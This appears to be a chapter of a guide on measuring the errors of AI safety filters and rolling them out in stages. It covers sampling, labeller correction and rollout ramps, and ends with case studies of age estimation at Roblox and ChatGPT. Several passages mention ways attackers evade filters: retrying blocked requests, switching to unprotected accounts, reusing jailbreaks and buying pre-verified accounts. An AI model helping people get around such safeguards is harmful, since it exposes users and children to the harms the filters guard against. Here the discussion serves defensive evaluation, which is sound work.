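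### Sampling by score

Filters often give fairly high scores even to the harmful exchanges they miss, so reviewers should focus on exchanges that score just below the threshold. Suppose that 4 of the 5 daily misses are among the 50,000 highest-scoring exchanges below it. Then one in 12,500 exchanges in that band is a miss, and about 37,500 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes 625 hours of reading instead of 100,000.

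Wei and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. They built a crude keyword filter that was right nearly 95% of the time but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. To estimate how many it had missed, they used a separate model's scores to sort the remaining comments into bands, then sampled from each band. The best version of the method needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling.

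The saving was much smaller than on the invented service because toxic comments made up 4.1% of what the filter let through, which is common enough for random sampling to find them easily. Wei and colleagues recommend using bands with equal numbers of comments and labelling a small pilot sample in each to find out where more labels would help most. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people make the final judgement.

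Reviewers who read some bands more heavily than others have to correct for it. Each miss they find counts as one divided by the chance that its exchange had of entering the sample:

estimated misses = sum of (1 / chance of being sampled) over all the misses found

On the invented service, a day's sampling might look like this:

| Unflagged exchanges | Number a day | Labelled | Weight of each label | Actual misses | Misses found on a typical day | Estimated misses |
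|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 12,500 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All lower scores | about 9,945,000 | 10,000 | about 994 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One miss in 22,500 labels gives a weighted estimate of 4 misses a day across all unflagged traffic, compared with a true figure of 5. The unweighted estimate would be about 444.

The weighted estimate is unbiased, so it averages 5 over a very large number of days, but it can be well off on any single day. It is 0 on about 32% of days, 4 on about 42%, and 8 or more on about 26%. The sample includes the low-scoring miss only about once in 994 days, and on that day the estimate is about 990 too high. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes a milder case of the same problem, in which a random sample should contain one error on average. About 37% of such samples contain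 none, so the estimate is zero, and about 26% contain two or more, so the estimate is at least double the true number.

The image-sharing service Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which sets each item's chance of selection in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. The method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

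Concentrating the sample too heavily on high scores widens the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled then carried very large weights. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimate stayed practically unbiased, but its interval grew by up to 63%. Violations made up 0.5% of the simulated items, 500 times the base rate on the invented service.

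A rough count of misses can give a useful estimate of recall. Three days of the sampling in the table give 37,500 labels from the band below the threshold and find three misses on average. The 95% range for the band is then about 0.8 to 12 misses a day. If staff have read every flag and know that the filter catches 95 harmful exchanges a day, recall is between 89% and 99%, provided no misses lie outside the band. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes that recall estimated this way is slightly biased even when both counts are unbiased, because it is a ratio, but here that bias matters far less than the assumption that no misses lie outside the band.

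### Harm that scores low

Over the same three days, reviewers also label 30,000 lower-scoring exchanges and probably find no misses. By the rule of three, up to one in 10,000 lower-scoring exchanges could still be a miss. That is almost 1,000 misses a day, and recall could be as low as about 9%. Lowering that upper limit to 100 misses a day would take about 300,000 labels.

A filter is likely to give harmful traffic a low score when an attacker uses a disguise, or seeks a kind of harm, that the filter has never learned to detect. For example, reviewing traffic that scored just below the threshold would find few of the long-prompt attacks that Kramár and colleagues' averaging probes missed.

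Reviewers therefore need ways of finding suspicious exchanges that don't depend on the new filter's score. They can use another model's score, reports from users, or the accounts of people the company has already banned. They can also check the exchanges that the old filter flagged and the new one let through, which numbered 4,300 a day in the earlier comparison. Each source can have its own sampling rate, and the weighting still works if staff record each exchange's chance of being selected.

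Comparing two filters can also make the new one look better than it is. If the filters made their mistakes independently, a team could estimate the total number of harmful exchanges by multiplying the numbers caught by each filter and dividing by the number both caught. Suppose there are 100 harmful exchanges a day. The old filter catches 90, and the new one catches the same 90 and five more. The formula gives 90 × 95 / 90 = 95, so the new filter appears to have caught everything, when it missed five. Filters trained on similar data probably miss many of the same exchanges, which this method can't detect.

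A team can also measure something more common. Kaur observes that a stricter scoring rule, which counts borderline answers as failures, raises the measured failure rate and can make it large enough to estimate. For example, the team could count answers that give partial help with a weapon. This is useful only if the rate of partial help rises and falls with the rate of serious help, which the team would have to check separately.

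For harmful exchanges that the filter scores low, the best remaining evidence usually comes from red-teaming and from known harmful examples that staff send through the live service. Both measure recall only on attacks that someone has already thought of.

### Blocked exchanges and random pass-through

Once a filter starts blocking, nobody sees what would have happened in the exchanges it stopped. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, so the known outcomes come from an unrepresentative group. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when only patients selected for a definitive test learn whether they have the disease (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing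 evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem as judging a new system on data collected under the old one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues handle missing outcomes by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, so what those people do after release can be observed. A filter with a single threshold doesn't allow this comparison because it applies the same standard to all traffic.

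The payment company Stripe instead collected the missing data by letting through a small random share of the payments that its fraud model would have blocked. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained this method with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, the model gives 900,000 a score too low to block, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. It would block the other 100,000, but the company lets a random 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so the model would have stopped about 80,000 of about 90,000 fraudulent payments, a recall of 89%.

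Letting through a flat 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting through more payments with scores near the threshold and hardly any with the highest scores, then weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of being let through. A company could set a budget for the fraud it allows this way, such as $10,000 a month. Stripe found that the method can produce unstable results. If it let through one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest scores, each one had a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day window.

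A company can estimate most safety filters' errors without letting a random sample of blocked requests through. Stripe can't tell whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, because the evidence would have been a complaint from the cardholder weeks later. When a filter blocks a request for bomb instructions, the evidence is in the request, so a reviewer can label it without anyone receiving the instructions. If the filter stopped the exchange before the model answered, the company can generate the answer later and show it only to reviewers, to check whether the model would have refused anyway. This works only if the company is allowed to keep the request. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly uses experts' judgements in place of missing outcomes when those judgements are consistent.

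Labels work less well when the harm depends on facts outside the text, such as whether someone asking how to break into a network has the owner's permission. Letting the request through probably wouldn't show whether they had permission either, because the AI company may never hear about a resulting attack. Stripe's method works because cardholders eventually report most fraud, but AI companies rarely get such reports.

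Fraud also has a higher base rate, affecting about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*, or 100 times the base rate on the invented service. If the invented service let through a random 5% of the exchanges it flags, that would be about 255 a day, of which only about 5 would be harmful. In a month, it would give harmful answers to about 140 requests it could have blocked, unless another safeguard stopped them. Labelling the same flags would measure precision at least as well.

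Pass-through, which lets users receive answers that the filter would have withheld, would be indefensible for a filter against weapons of mass destruction. A company can cap its loss from a fraudulent payment and refund the victim, but it cannot cap the harm from an answer that helps someone build a weapon or compensate for it with a refund. Pass-through can be reasonable for mild harms such as insults or off-topic requests, particularly if the team wants to know what users do after receiving these answers.

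A team that uses pass-through shouldn't make the random choice separately for every request. At a 5% pass-through rate, an attacker who sends a blocked request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Manapat recommends allowing or blocking a whole payment session, because fraudsters also retry declined cards. A chat service could similarly make the choice once per account, though an attacker could still open more accounts.

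### Correcting for mistakes by labellers

All the estimates so far assume that the labels are right. If a team knows how often its labellers are wrong, it can correct for their mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity (recall) is the share of harmful exchanges that the labeller labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless exchanges that it labels harmless. The observed rate is the sum of correct harmful labels (sensitivity × true rate) and false alarms ((1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)). Solving for the true rate gives the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI labellers, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled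 examples.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 when judging whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. If an AI labeller with these error rates marked 40% of a sample as harmful, the corrected figure would be (0.40 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 44%. This correction is small and probably reliable.

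On the invented service, harm is much rarer:

| What the labeller reads | Actually harmful | Labelled harmful | Share of "harmful" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test set that is half harmful | 50% | 45% | 96% |
| Flagged exchanges | 1.9% | 4.8% | 34% |
| The band just below the threshold | 0.008% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| All traffic | 0.001% | 3.2% | 0.03% |

For the flagged exchanges, the formula corrects 4.8% back to 1.9% if specificity is exactly 0.968. But that specificity comes from 94 pairs, of which the labeller got three wrong, so the labeller's true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The corrected share of harmful exchanges would be 4.7% at the lower rate and negative, which is impossible, at the higher one.

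The correction can't produce a usable rate for traffic as a whole, because an error of 0.001 percentage points in the estimate of the labeller's specificity changes the corrected rate by more than the base rate. Just to show that the labeller's false alarm rate is below the base rate, the labeller would have to label about 300,000 harmless examples without a mistake.

Dobi and colleagues discuss the same problem at higher rates of harm. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the violations it reports are false. So they write their labeller's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, and apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. On the invented service, that threshold would be about one wrong label in a million.

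Sampling weights make false alarms even more damaging. In the day's sample above, each low-scoring exchange represents about 994 others, so wrongly labelling a harmless one as harmful adds about 994 misses that never happened to the estimate.

The formula can also fail when the labeller is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, this number is 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. GPT-5.4's value is 0.839, which is high enough that the formula's failure on the invented service is due entirely to the rarity of harm.

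The correction also assumes that the labeller is equally accurate on all exchanges. The filter flags truly harmful exchanges and the harmless ones that look most dangerous, so a labeller probably raises more false alarms on flagged exchanges than on ordinary chats. Pinterest deals with this by having people check a random subset of the sample the AI labelled.

The most practical remedy is for people to read everything that an AI labeller marks as harmful. The team samples 12,500 exchanges a day just below the threshold, and GPT-5.4's error rates imply that it would mark about 400 of them as harmful. People can read those 400 in under seven hours and remove most of the false alarms. The team then divides the number of confirmed misses by the AI's sensitivity, to account for harmful exchanges that the AI failed to mark. This works only if the AI's sensitivity on real misses is known and reasonably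 high.

An AI labeller's sensitivity can be close to zero without anyone noticing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The formula can't help here, because when the observed rate is zero, its estimate of the true rate is never above zero.

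In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge in that system noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had never connected its findings to the check that decided whether a conversation passed. A team should therefore test its whole labelling process with known harmful examples, including the step that turns a label into a number on a dashboard.

People also miss things. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. They disagreed on 8 others, 7 of which contained a real defect that one annotator had overlooked. The annotator who found fewer therefore missed at least 6 of about 15. These were defects in an ordering service rather than dangerous content, but a team that treats one reviewer's labels as the truth will probably overestimate its filter's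 recall.

### Errors per request and per session

An error rate also depends on what the team counts. If a filter flags 0.05% of requests and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ:

| Requests in a session | Sessions with at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

A rate per session, like the one Anthropic gives for Fable 5, can't be compared directly with a rate per request, because a session can include many requests. Someone who asks a chatbot one question will almost never trigger the filter, but a programmer whose AI agent makes 200 requests in an afternoon will trigger it in about one session in ten. If each flag stops the agent, the filter will seem very unreliable to the programmer.

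Flags in live traffic tend to cluster in certain sessions, such as a biologist's. If every session has 200 requests and 0.05% of requests are flagged, the share of sessions with a flag could be anywhere from 0.05%, if the filter flags every request in a few sessions, to 10%, if no session has more than one flag. A team that logs session identifiers can count the affected sessions directly.

Clustering also makes estimates less certain than they appear. If one customer's script causes 1,000 of the day's 5,095 flags, a random sample of 500 will contain about 98 from that script, and the team will learn little more from reading all of them than from reading one. The team can allow for this by calculating its margin of error from whole sessions or accounts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly calculates its margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole scientific papers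 at random and recalculating the result each time.

Recall also depends on whether it is measured per request or per account. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, someone who sends ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one past it. One success may be all the attacker needs if the filter blocks requests. But if it sends accounts to human reviewers, one flag may be enough to expose the attacker, and even a recall of 50% per request would give a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the ten. An attacker with a working jailbreak will reuse it, though, so misses tend to cluster, and the chance of catching that person at all may be much lower.

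## Enforcing the filter in steps and what waiting costs

Once a team knows roughly how often its filter is wrong, it can turn on blocking, usually for a small group of users first. While that group grows over days or weeks, everyone else lacks the new protection. On the invented service, where the filter would stop 95 harmful exchanges a day, a rollout lasting weeks could let hundreds through.

### Who gets the filter first

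Company staff are a good first group because they report faults quickly and don't leave when something breaks. A few dozen employees can find that a refusal appears as a blank screen, or that the service keeps sending text after the filter raises a flag. But their flag rate is a poor guide to the public's, since they use the product differently and may know what the filter looks for.

Starting with vetted customers tests the filter on real work, including agents that make hundreds of requests in a session, and these customers usually know whom to complain to. Starting with one product keeps a fault from affecting the others. Starting with one country means support staff need fewer languages and lawyers have fewer laws to check.

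Of these groups, only a random share resembles the whole service. The flag rate in a random 1% of accounts is a fair estimate for the other 99%, while a month of traffic from the Netherlands may poorly predict the flag rate in Brazil. A team can also combine the groups, starting with staff for a day or two, then adding willing customers, then random shares of increasing size.

### Splitting by request, account or region

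The simplest random split is by request, but as with random pass-through, a blocked user can just send the request again. If the filter acts on half of requests, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five more tries will get through. Splitting by request also puts the same person in both groups, so the team can't tell whether the filter drives people away.

Splitting by account fixes both problems, at least for people with one account. An attacker can still open several, but that takes more work than resending a message, especially if each account needs a phone number or a payment card. The team can make evasion harder still by enforcing the filter on every account opened after the ramp began. It would then leave those accounts out of the comparison.

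A single business account may carry the traffic of thousands of people, so teams should assign their largest customers by hand. If a customer with 5% of all traffic is placed in a 1% canary, the canary grows to about 6% of traffic.

Splitting by region is weak against attackers, who can use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. It also makes comparisons harder, because countries differ in language, news and holidays. But it makes sense when users interact with each other. For example, if a game restricts chat by age and checks the ages of a random half of its players, many friends will end up in different groups.

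Attackers who look for accounts without the filter can also make it seem much better than it is. Suppose 100 harmful requests a day are split evenly between protected and unprotected accounts. The filter stops 48 of the 50 requests from protected accounts, but 30 of the blocked users get their answer through a second, unprotected account. The team counts 2 harmful answers among protected accounts and 80 among unprotected ones, which looks like a 98% reduction. The actual total has fallen by 18%, from 100 to 82.

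### A ramp with stopping rules

A ramp for the invented service might take two weeks:

| Stage | Wrong flags a day if all is well | Harmful exchanges a day in this share | Return to the previous setup if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of accounts for 3 days | 50 | 1 | The filter flags five or more accounts within 15 minutes, or any text reaches a user after a flag |
| 10% for 4 days | 500 | 10 | The flag rate exceeds 0.06% over a full day, or the filter catches fewer than 95 of 100 known harmful test exchanges |
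| 50% for 7 days | 2,500 | 50 | The flag rate exceeds 0.3% in any language or product with over 10,000 exchanges a day, or blocked users leave at more than an agreed rate |

The 15-minute rule can run automatically. In 15 minutes, a 1% canary handles about 1,040 exchanges and normally flags at most one. A fault that made the filter wrongly flag 2% of traffic would produce about 21 flags. If flags were independent, five in one 15-minute window would occur by chance about once every six or seven weeks. Real flags cluster, so the rule counts accounts to prevent one biologist who triggers many flags from stopping the release.

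Some faults are too small to see in the 1% canary. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 2% of exchanges in a language with 20,000 exchanges a day. The canary would contain four of these flags a day among 50 others, but the 50% stage would contain 200. The canary also provides almost no information about missed harm, because it should contain only about three harmful exchanges in three days.

To find out whether blocking drives people away, the team should keep running the filter silently on the accounts it doesn't yet block. Suppose that 1% of users get flagged and that blocking makes a fifth of them leave. Retention across all users would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, for example from 80% to 79.8%, and detecting that reliably would take about 640,000 accounts in each group. With the silent results, the team can instead compare the users it blocked with those the filter would have blocked.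 The difference between these groups would be 20 points, which the team could detect with fewer than 100 flagged accounts in each.

Checking the results every day raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team runs one test a day for 14 days, each with a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the chance for each test to about 0.36% brings the overall chance back to 5%.

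The written rules should also cover speeding up the rollout. If reviewers find someone in the unprotected share of traffic getting serious help with a weapon, the team should be able to extend the filter to everyone that day.

### What waiting costs

This ramp forgoes about ten days of full protection:

3 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.90 + 7 × 0.50 = 10.07 days

At 95 harmful exchanges a day, about 957 get through that an immediate full launch would have stopped.

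In return, the ramp limits the damage from faults. Suppose enforcement has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 2%, and staff notice it after a day. A full launch would then wrongly block about 195,000 extra exchanges, compared with 1,950 in a 1% canary. Given the 10% chance of a fault, the ramp would avoid an expected 19,300 or so wrongful blocks, or about 20 for each harmful exchange let through. If these were the only wrongful blocks, gradual enforcement would be better than a full launch only if one harmful exchange did less harm than about 20 wrongful blocks.

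Even a filter that works properly blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day on this service, or about 53 for every harmful exchange it stops. The filter is therefore worth enforcing only if a harmful exchange is at least as bad as 53 wrongful blocks. The ramp postpones these routine blocks too, and counting them raises the break-even point from 20 to 73. So the ramp is the best choice only if one harmful exchange is as bad as 53 to 73 wrongful blocks. Below that range the team shouldn't enforce the filter at all, and above it the team should enforce it everywhere at once.

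This range is narrow, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column below leaves out routine blocks.

| Change to the assumptions | Harmful exchanges let through | Expected wrongful blocks avoided | Blocks avoided per harmful exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 957 | 19,300 | 20 |
| The fault has a 1% chance | 957 | 1,930 | 2 |
| After a full launch, staff notice the fault within an hour | 957 | 620 | 0.6 |
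| Staff take three days to notice the fault | 957 | 57,900 | 61 |
| The ramp is 1% for one day, then everyone | 94 | 19,300 | 205 |
| The three stages last an hour each, and an alarm sounds after 15 minutes | 9 | 200 | 21 |
| An older filter already stops 90 of the 95 | 50 | 19,300 | 383 |

A good silent run makes the 1% figure more plausible than 10%, since it would already have revealed a filter that scored 2% of traffic as harmful. The remaining faults appear only when the service acts on the verdicts, such as a program loading the wrong threshold. Some of these are obvious at full scale, because 195,000 extra refusals a day would probably lead to complaints within minutes.

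Most of the two weeks adds no protection against this fault, because staff notice it on the first day. The later stages help catch slower problems, such as faults in less common languages or users gradually leaving. A team that worries mainly about sudden faults should build a fast alarm and use hour-long stages.

Having the older filter in the last row makes a long ramp much easier to justify, provided the two filters wrongly block exchanges about equally often. In the earlier example of a silent run, the old filter flagged 2,300 more exchanges a day than the new one, nearly all of them harmless. Keeping it in use during the ramp would cause about 23,000 extra wrongful blocks, more than the 19,300 that the ramp prevents. The ramp would then increase wrongful blocks as well as let more harmful exchanges through.

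### When the harm could be catastrophic

A harmful exchange may well do less harm than 73 wrongful blocks if the filter targets insults, but it almost certainly does far more if the filter targets biological weapons. If one such exchange in a million led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, the 957 harmful exchanges that the ramp lets through would cause about one expected death. Few people would accept that to avoid about 70,000 wrongful blocks.

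The figure of one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Even a small chance that it is one in 100,000 raises the expected harm a lot. A company that wrongly blocks a chemist's question can also apologize and answer it the next day, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen.

For catastrophic harms, a company should enforce a strict filter on everyone from the start and loosen it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. The loosening should also happen in steps, starting with a random 1% of accounts. On the invented service, the strict threshold described earlier stops 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks about 50,000 harmless ones a day. Loosening it for 1% of accounts lets through one more harmful exchange about every 25 days, while the team learns how many legitimate users get answers that the strict threshold blocked.

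Strict enforcement causes about 630,000 extra wrongful blocks in ordinary use over two weeks. Developers can still release the software itself over a few hours to guard against a fault that takes down the whole service.

### Rollouts that double as experiments

In a stepped-wedge design, every group eventually gets the filter, but chance decides the order. In the late 1980s, The Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine in this way, one vaccination team after another. For a safety filter, the groups could be countries or large customers:

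| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| B | Silent | Silent | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| C | Silent | Silent | Silent | Enforced | Enforced |
| D | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Enforced |

Each group can be compared with its own past and with the groups still waiting. Suppose that complaints in group A rise from 40 to 58 per 100,000 sessions when enforcement starts in week 2. In group B, which is still waiting, they rise from 60 to 66, perhaps because of something in the news. If A would otherwise have risen by the same 6, the filter caused about 12 of the 18 extra complaints. A full analysis fits all groups and weeks together:

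complaints = usual level of the group + effect of the week + effect of the filter

If the groups are equal in size and week 1 is part of the silent run, this design loses the equivalent of 10.5 days of full protection, which lets through about 1,000 harmful exchanges. That is close to the number let through by the two-week ramp, but the first step covers 25% of traffic, so a short canary should come before it.

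Four groups can receive the filter in only 24 orders, so a test based solely on the random order cannot produce a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. The analysis also goes wrong if attackers move from group A to group D, or if the filter's effect changes as people get used to it. When a team can assign the filter to accounts at random, that is usually better.

Either kind of experiment measures the filter's side effects more easily than how well it protects people. Complaints and users leaving are common enough to count, but serious harm is rare and the company often doesn't see it.

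*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The company's model uses about a hundred company policies to judge whether accounts are risky. In one use, it reviews decisions to freeze accounts and releases accounts it rates as harmless with high confidence. The company randomly assigned users to this review or to the existing policy over the same period, and changed no other model or policy. With the new model, wrongful penalties fell by about 70% and users were significantly more active each week. The relative increase in weekly activity was somewhere between the high single digits and the low double digits in percent.

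The random split is good evidence that the model increased activity. But the company withheld absolute numbers, thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons, and Wu and colleagues say the results support the claim that the system works but don't measure the size of its effect. The 70% fall can't be used in the calculation above, because it could mean going from 10 wrongful penalties per thousand accounts to 3, or from 1 to 0.3.

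Higher activity is also weak evidence that the released users were harmless, because a scammer whose account is unfrozen becomes more active too. The company would need to compare later fraud reports or rule violations in the two groups.

The offline results are more informative. At a threshold where 95% of the accounts it flagged were risky, the model found 71.3% of all risky accounts, compared with 56.2% for a similar model without the extra training on company policies. The 95% interval for the difference was 11.7 to 18.5 percentage points. On a second test set with equal numbers of each type of account, the advantage shrank to 1.4 points. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain for a company adopting the method, and it would need to run its own test to measure it.

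### Age estimation at Roblox

Some of the largest staged rollouts of 2025 and 2026 involved filters that estimate users' ages. These filters classify users rather than single exchanges, and the service then limits what suspected minors can see or whom they can talk to. Minors are far more common than people seeking weapons advice, so it is much easier to measure how often the filter misses minors or wrongly flags adults. About 1,000 accounts known to belong to minors are enough to estimate a 12% miss rate to within two percentage points.

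The gaming platform Roblox estimates age from a video selfie and limits chat to people of similar ages. The checks were voluntary from November 2025 and required for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands from early December (Roblox, 2025). Roblox planned to extend the requirement to the rest of the world in early January 2026.

There were warnings before any of this became compulsory. In early November, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints from adults classed as teenagers and teenagers classed as adults. In one case, the system did not recognize a bearded 16-year-old as 13 or older.

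The same errors appeared after the worldwide launch. FlowingData's *Age verification on Roblox using AI is not good* (2026) quotes a WIRED investigation that also found people on eBay selling accounts for as little as $4 that were already verified as belonging to children as young as nine. An adult who bought one could get into a child's chat group without having to fool the camera. According to 9to5Mac's *Act surprised*, Roblox replied that people couldn't expect everything to work on day one.

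In late January, Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast Follow Roadmap* reported that the company had begun testing repeat age checks for accounts that changed owners and for users whose behaviour didn't match their estimated age. It planned a full launch within weeks if the tests went well. It was also changing how it matched players, so that more of them would have someone they were allowed to talk to.

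Roblox first planned to let users redo an age check, then limited this to people the face scan had classed as adults. A child wrongly classed as an adult could correct the mistake, but someone classed as a child couldn't keep trying to look older. The rule also gave real adults another chance to pass as children, a risk one user had raised in reply to the original plan.

The replies to the update were overwhelmingly hostile, and the most popular were complaints about wrong age groups and silent servers. Because people rarely post when the system works, as one user pointed out, complaints can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is.

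The accuracy figure Roblox published doesn't settle this either. Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts* reports a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, based on tests by outside laboratories. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, the system would class 28% of children as adults on their 17th birthday and about 4% on their 15th. The average error doesn't show this difference, and the laboratory tests didn't cover account buying.

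Roblox later made the age estimate more important by using it to choose which version of the service a user gets. In BBC News' *Roblox defends expanded age‑checks after parents raise concerns over errors*, some parents say the system classed their children as adults and that this could weaken parental controls. The French child protection group e-Enfance encountered a wrong classification itself, according to its *Roblox launches Roblox Kids and Roblox Select*. Roblox told the British regulator Ofcom that parents get one chance to correct a child's age.

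Roblox's month of enforcement in three countries could have revealed how often the system misjudged faces. It was a weaker test of evasion, because a market for verified accounts is more likely to develop once users everywhere need one. The voluntary period was an even weaker test, since people who expected trouble could skip the check.

### Age prediction at ChatGPT, YouTube and Discord

OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, including the times of day they are active and how long they have had their accounts. When it announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom. *OpenAI aims to perfect age-prediction before launching adult mode in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the system in certain countries first.

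The wider release began on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that the company would learn from the rollout which signals improve accuracy, and that it applies teen protections when it is unsure of a user's age. Adults can remove these protections by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. This appeal reduces the harm of a wrong classification, though people have to give up some privacy to correct a mistake they didn't make.

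Adults soon complained of being stuck in teen mode. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* notes that this had been happening since tests began a couple of months earlier, and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. That can be reasonable if the company has counted the errors and judged them acceptable, but OpenAI hasn't published the count.

The opposite error is better known. OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be some 12 million people. OpenAI indefinitely postponed its planned "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic conversations.

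The same 12% matters more for adult mode than for teen protections. When OpenAI used the estimate only to add protections, a teenager it missed was no worse off than before. Once the estimate also unlocked erotic content, each missed teenager would gain access to it. A company can therefore sensibly start using a filter to restrict people before it is accurate enough to grant them permissions.

OpenAI planned to extend age prediction to the European Union within weeks of the January launch. Notebookcheck found that OpenAI's help page still gave this timeline on 18 August. By late November, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* no longer mentioned a delay and explained how users in Italy could verify their age.

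In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a separate version of the chatbot for anyone the system classifies as under 18. The worldwide rollout was due to finish within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. OpenAI had still not published false positive or false negative rates, as Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media complained in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

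The launch also extended alerts to parents whose children have dangerous conversations. Outsiders tested these alerts with their own accounts, much as a company can send known harmful exchanges through its live service. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes. The linked parent account received no alert, and other conversations of up to an hour produced none either. These conversations are too few to estimate a miss rate, but failures on such explicit messages suggest that the alerts needed more testing before the worldwide release.

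Android Authority reports that YouTube's age prediction also restricted many adults' accounts, and the owners had to prove their age to regain full access. Engadget reports that users of the chat service Discord found creative ways around age verification. Both kinds of failure were known by the time ChatGPT for Teens appeared.

### Is it fair to leave a comparison group unprotected?

One objection to all these experiments is that they deny some people a protection so that a company can collect data. The people at risk may not be users, such as someone who never agreed to be part of a test but loses money to a scam written with a chatbot.

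The usual defense of withholding the filter from some users during a test is that nobody yet knows whether it does more good than harm. Nobody had the filter before the test, and giving it to everyone without a comparison would also be an experiment, but developers would learn less from it. Medical researchers use a similar argument to justify trials in which some patients don't get the new treatment.

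This reply's strength depends on what the team already knows. It is strong for alerts to parents, which might save one teenager's life but might also put another at risk from an abusive parent or discourage others from asking for help. Josh Golin of the child advocacy group Fairplay told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried such features on a smaller group, to test whether they led to better outcomes for teenagers as well as whether they flagged the right conversations.

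The reply is much weaker for a weapons filter that has already caught real attempts during its silent run. The team knows the filter stops some serious harm and is mainly unsure how many harmless requests it will block. That uncertainty doesn't justify leaving people exposed to the harm.

Limited capacity can also justify a comparison group. The Gambia couldn't start vaccinating everywhere on the same day, so a random order was a fair way to decide who waited. A company can switch on most automated filters for everyone at once, but OpenAI's alerts require employees to review each flagged conversation before anyone contacts a parent, which the company aims to do within an hour. If OpenAI had too few reviewers at first, it could have offered the alerts to families in random order and learned from the comparison without withholding any alerts it had the capacity to provide.

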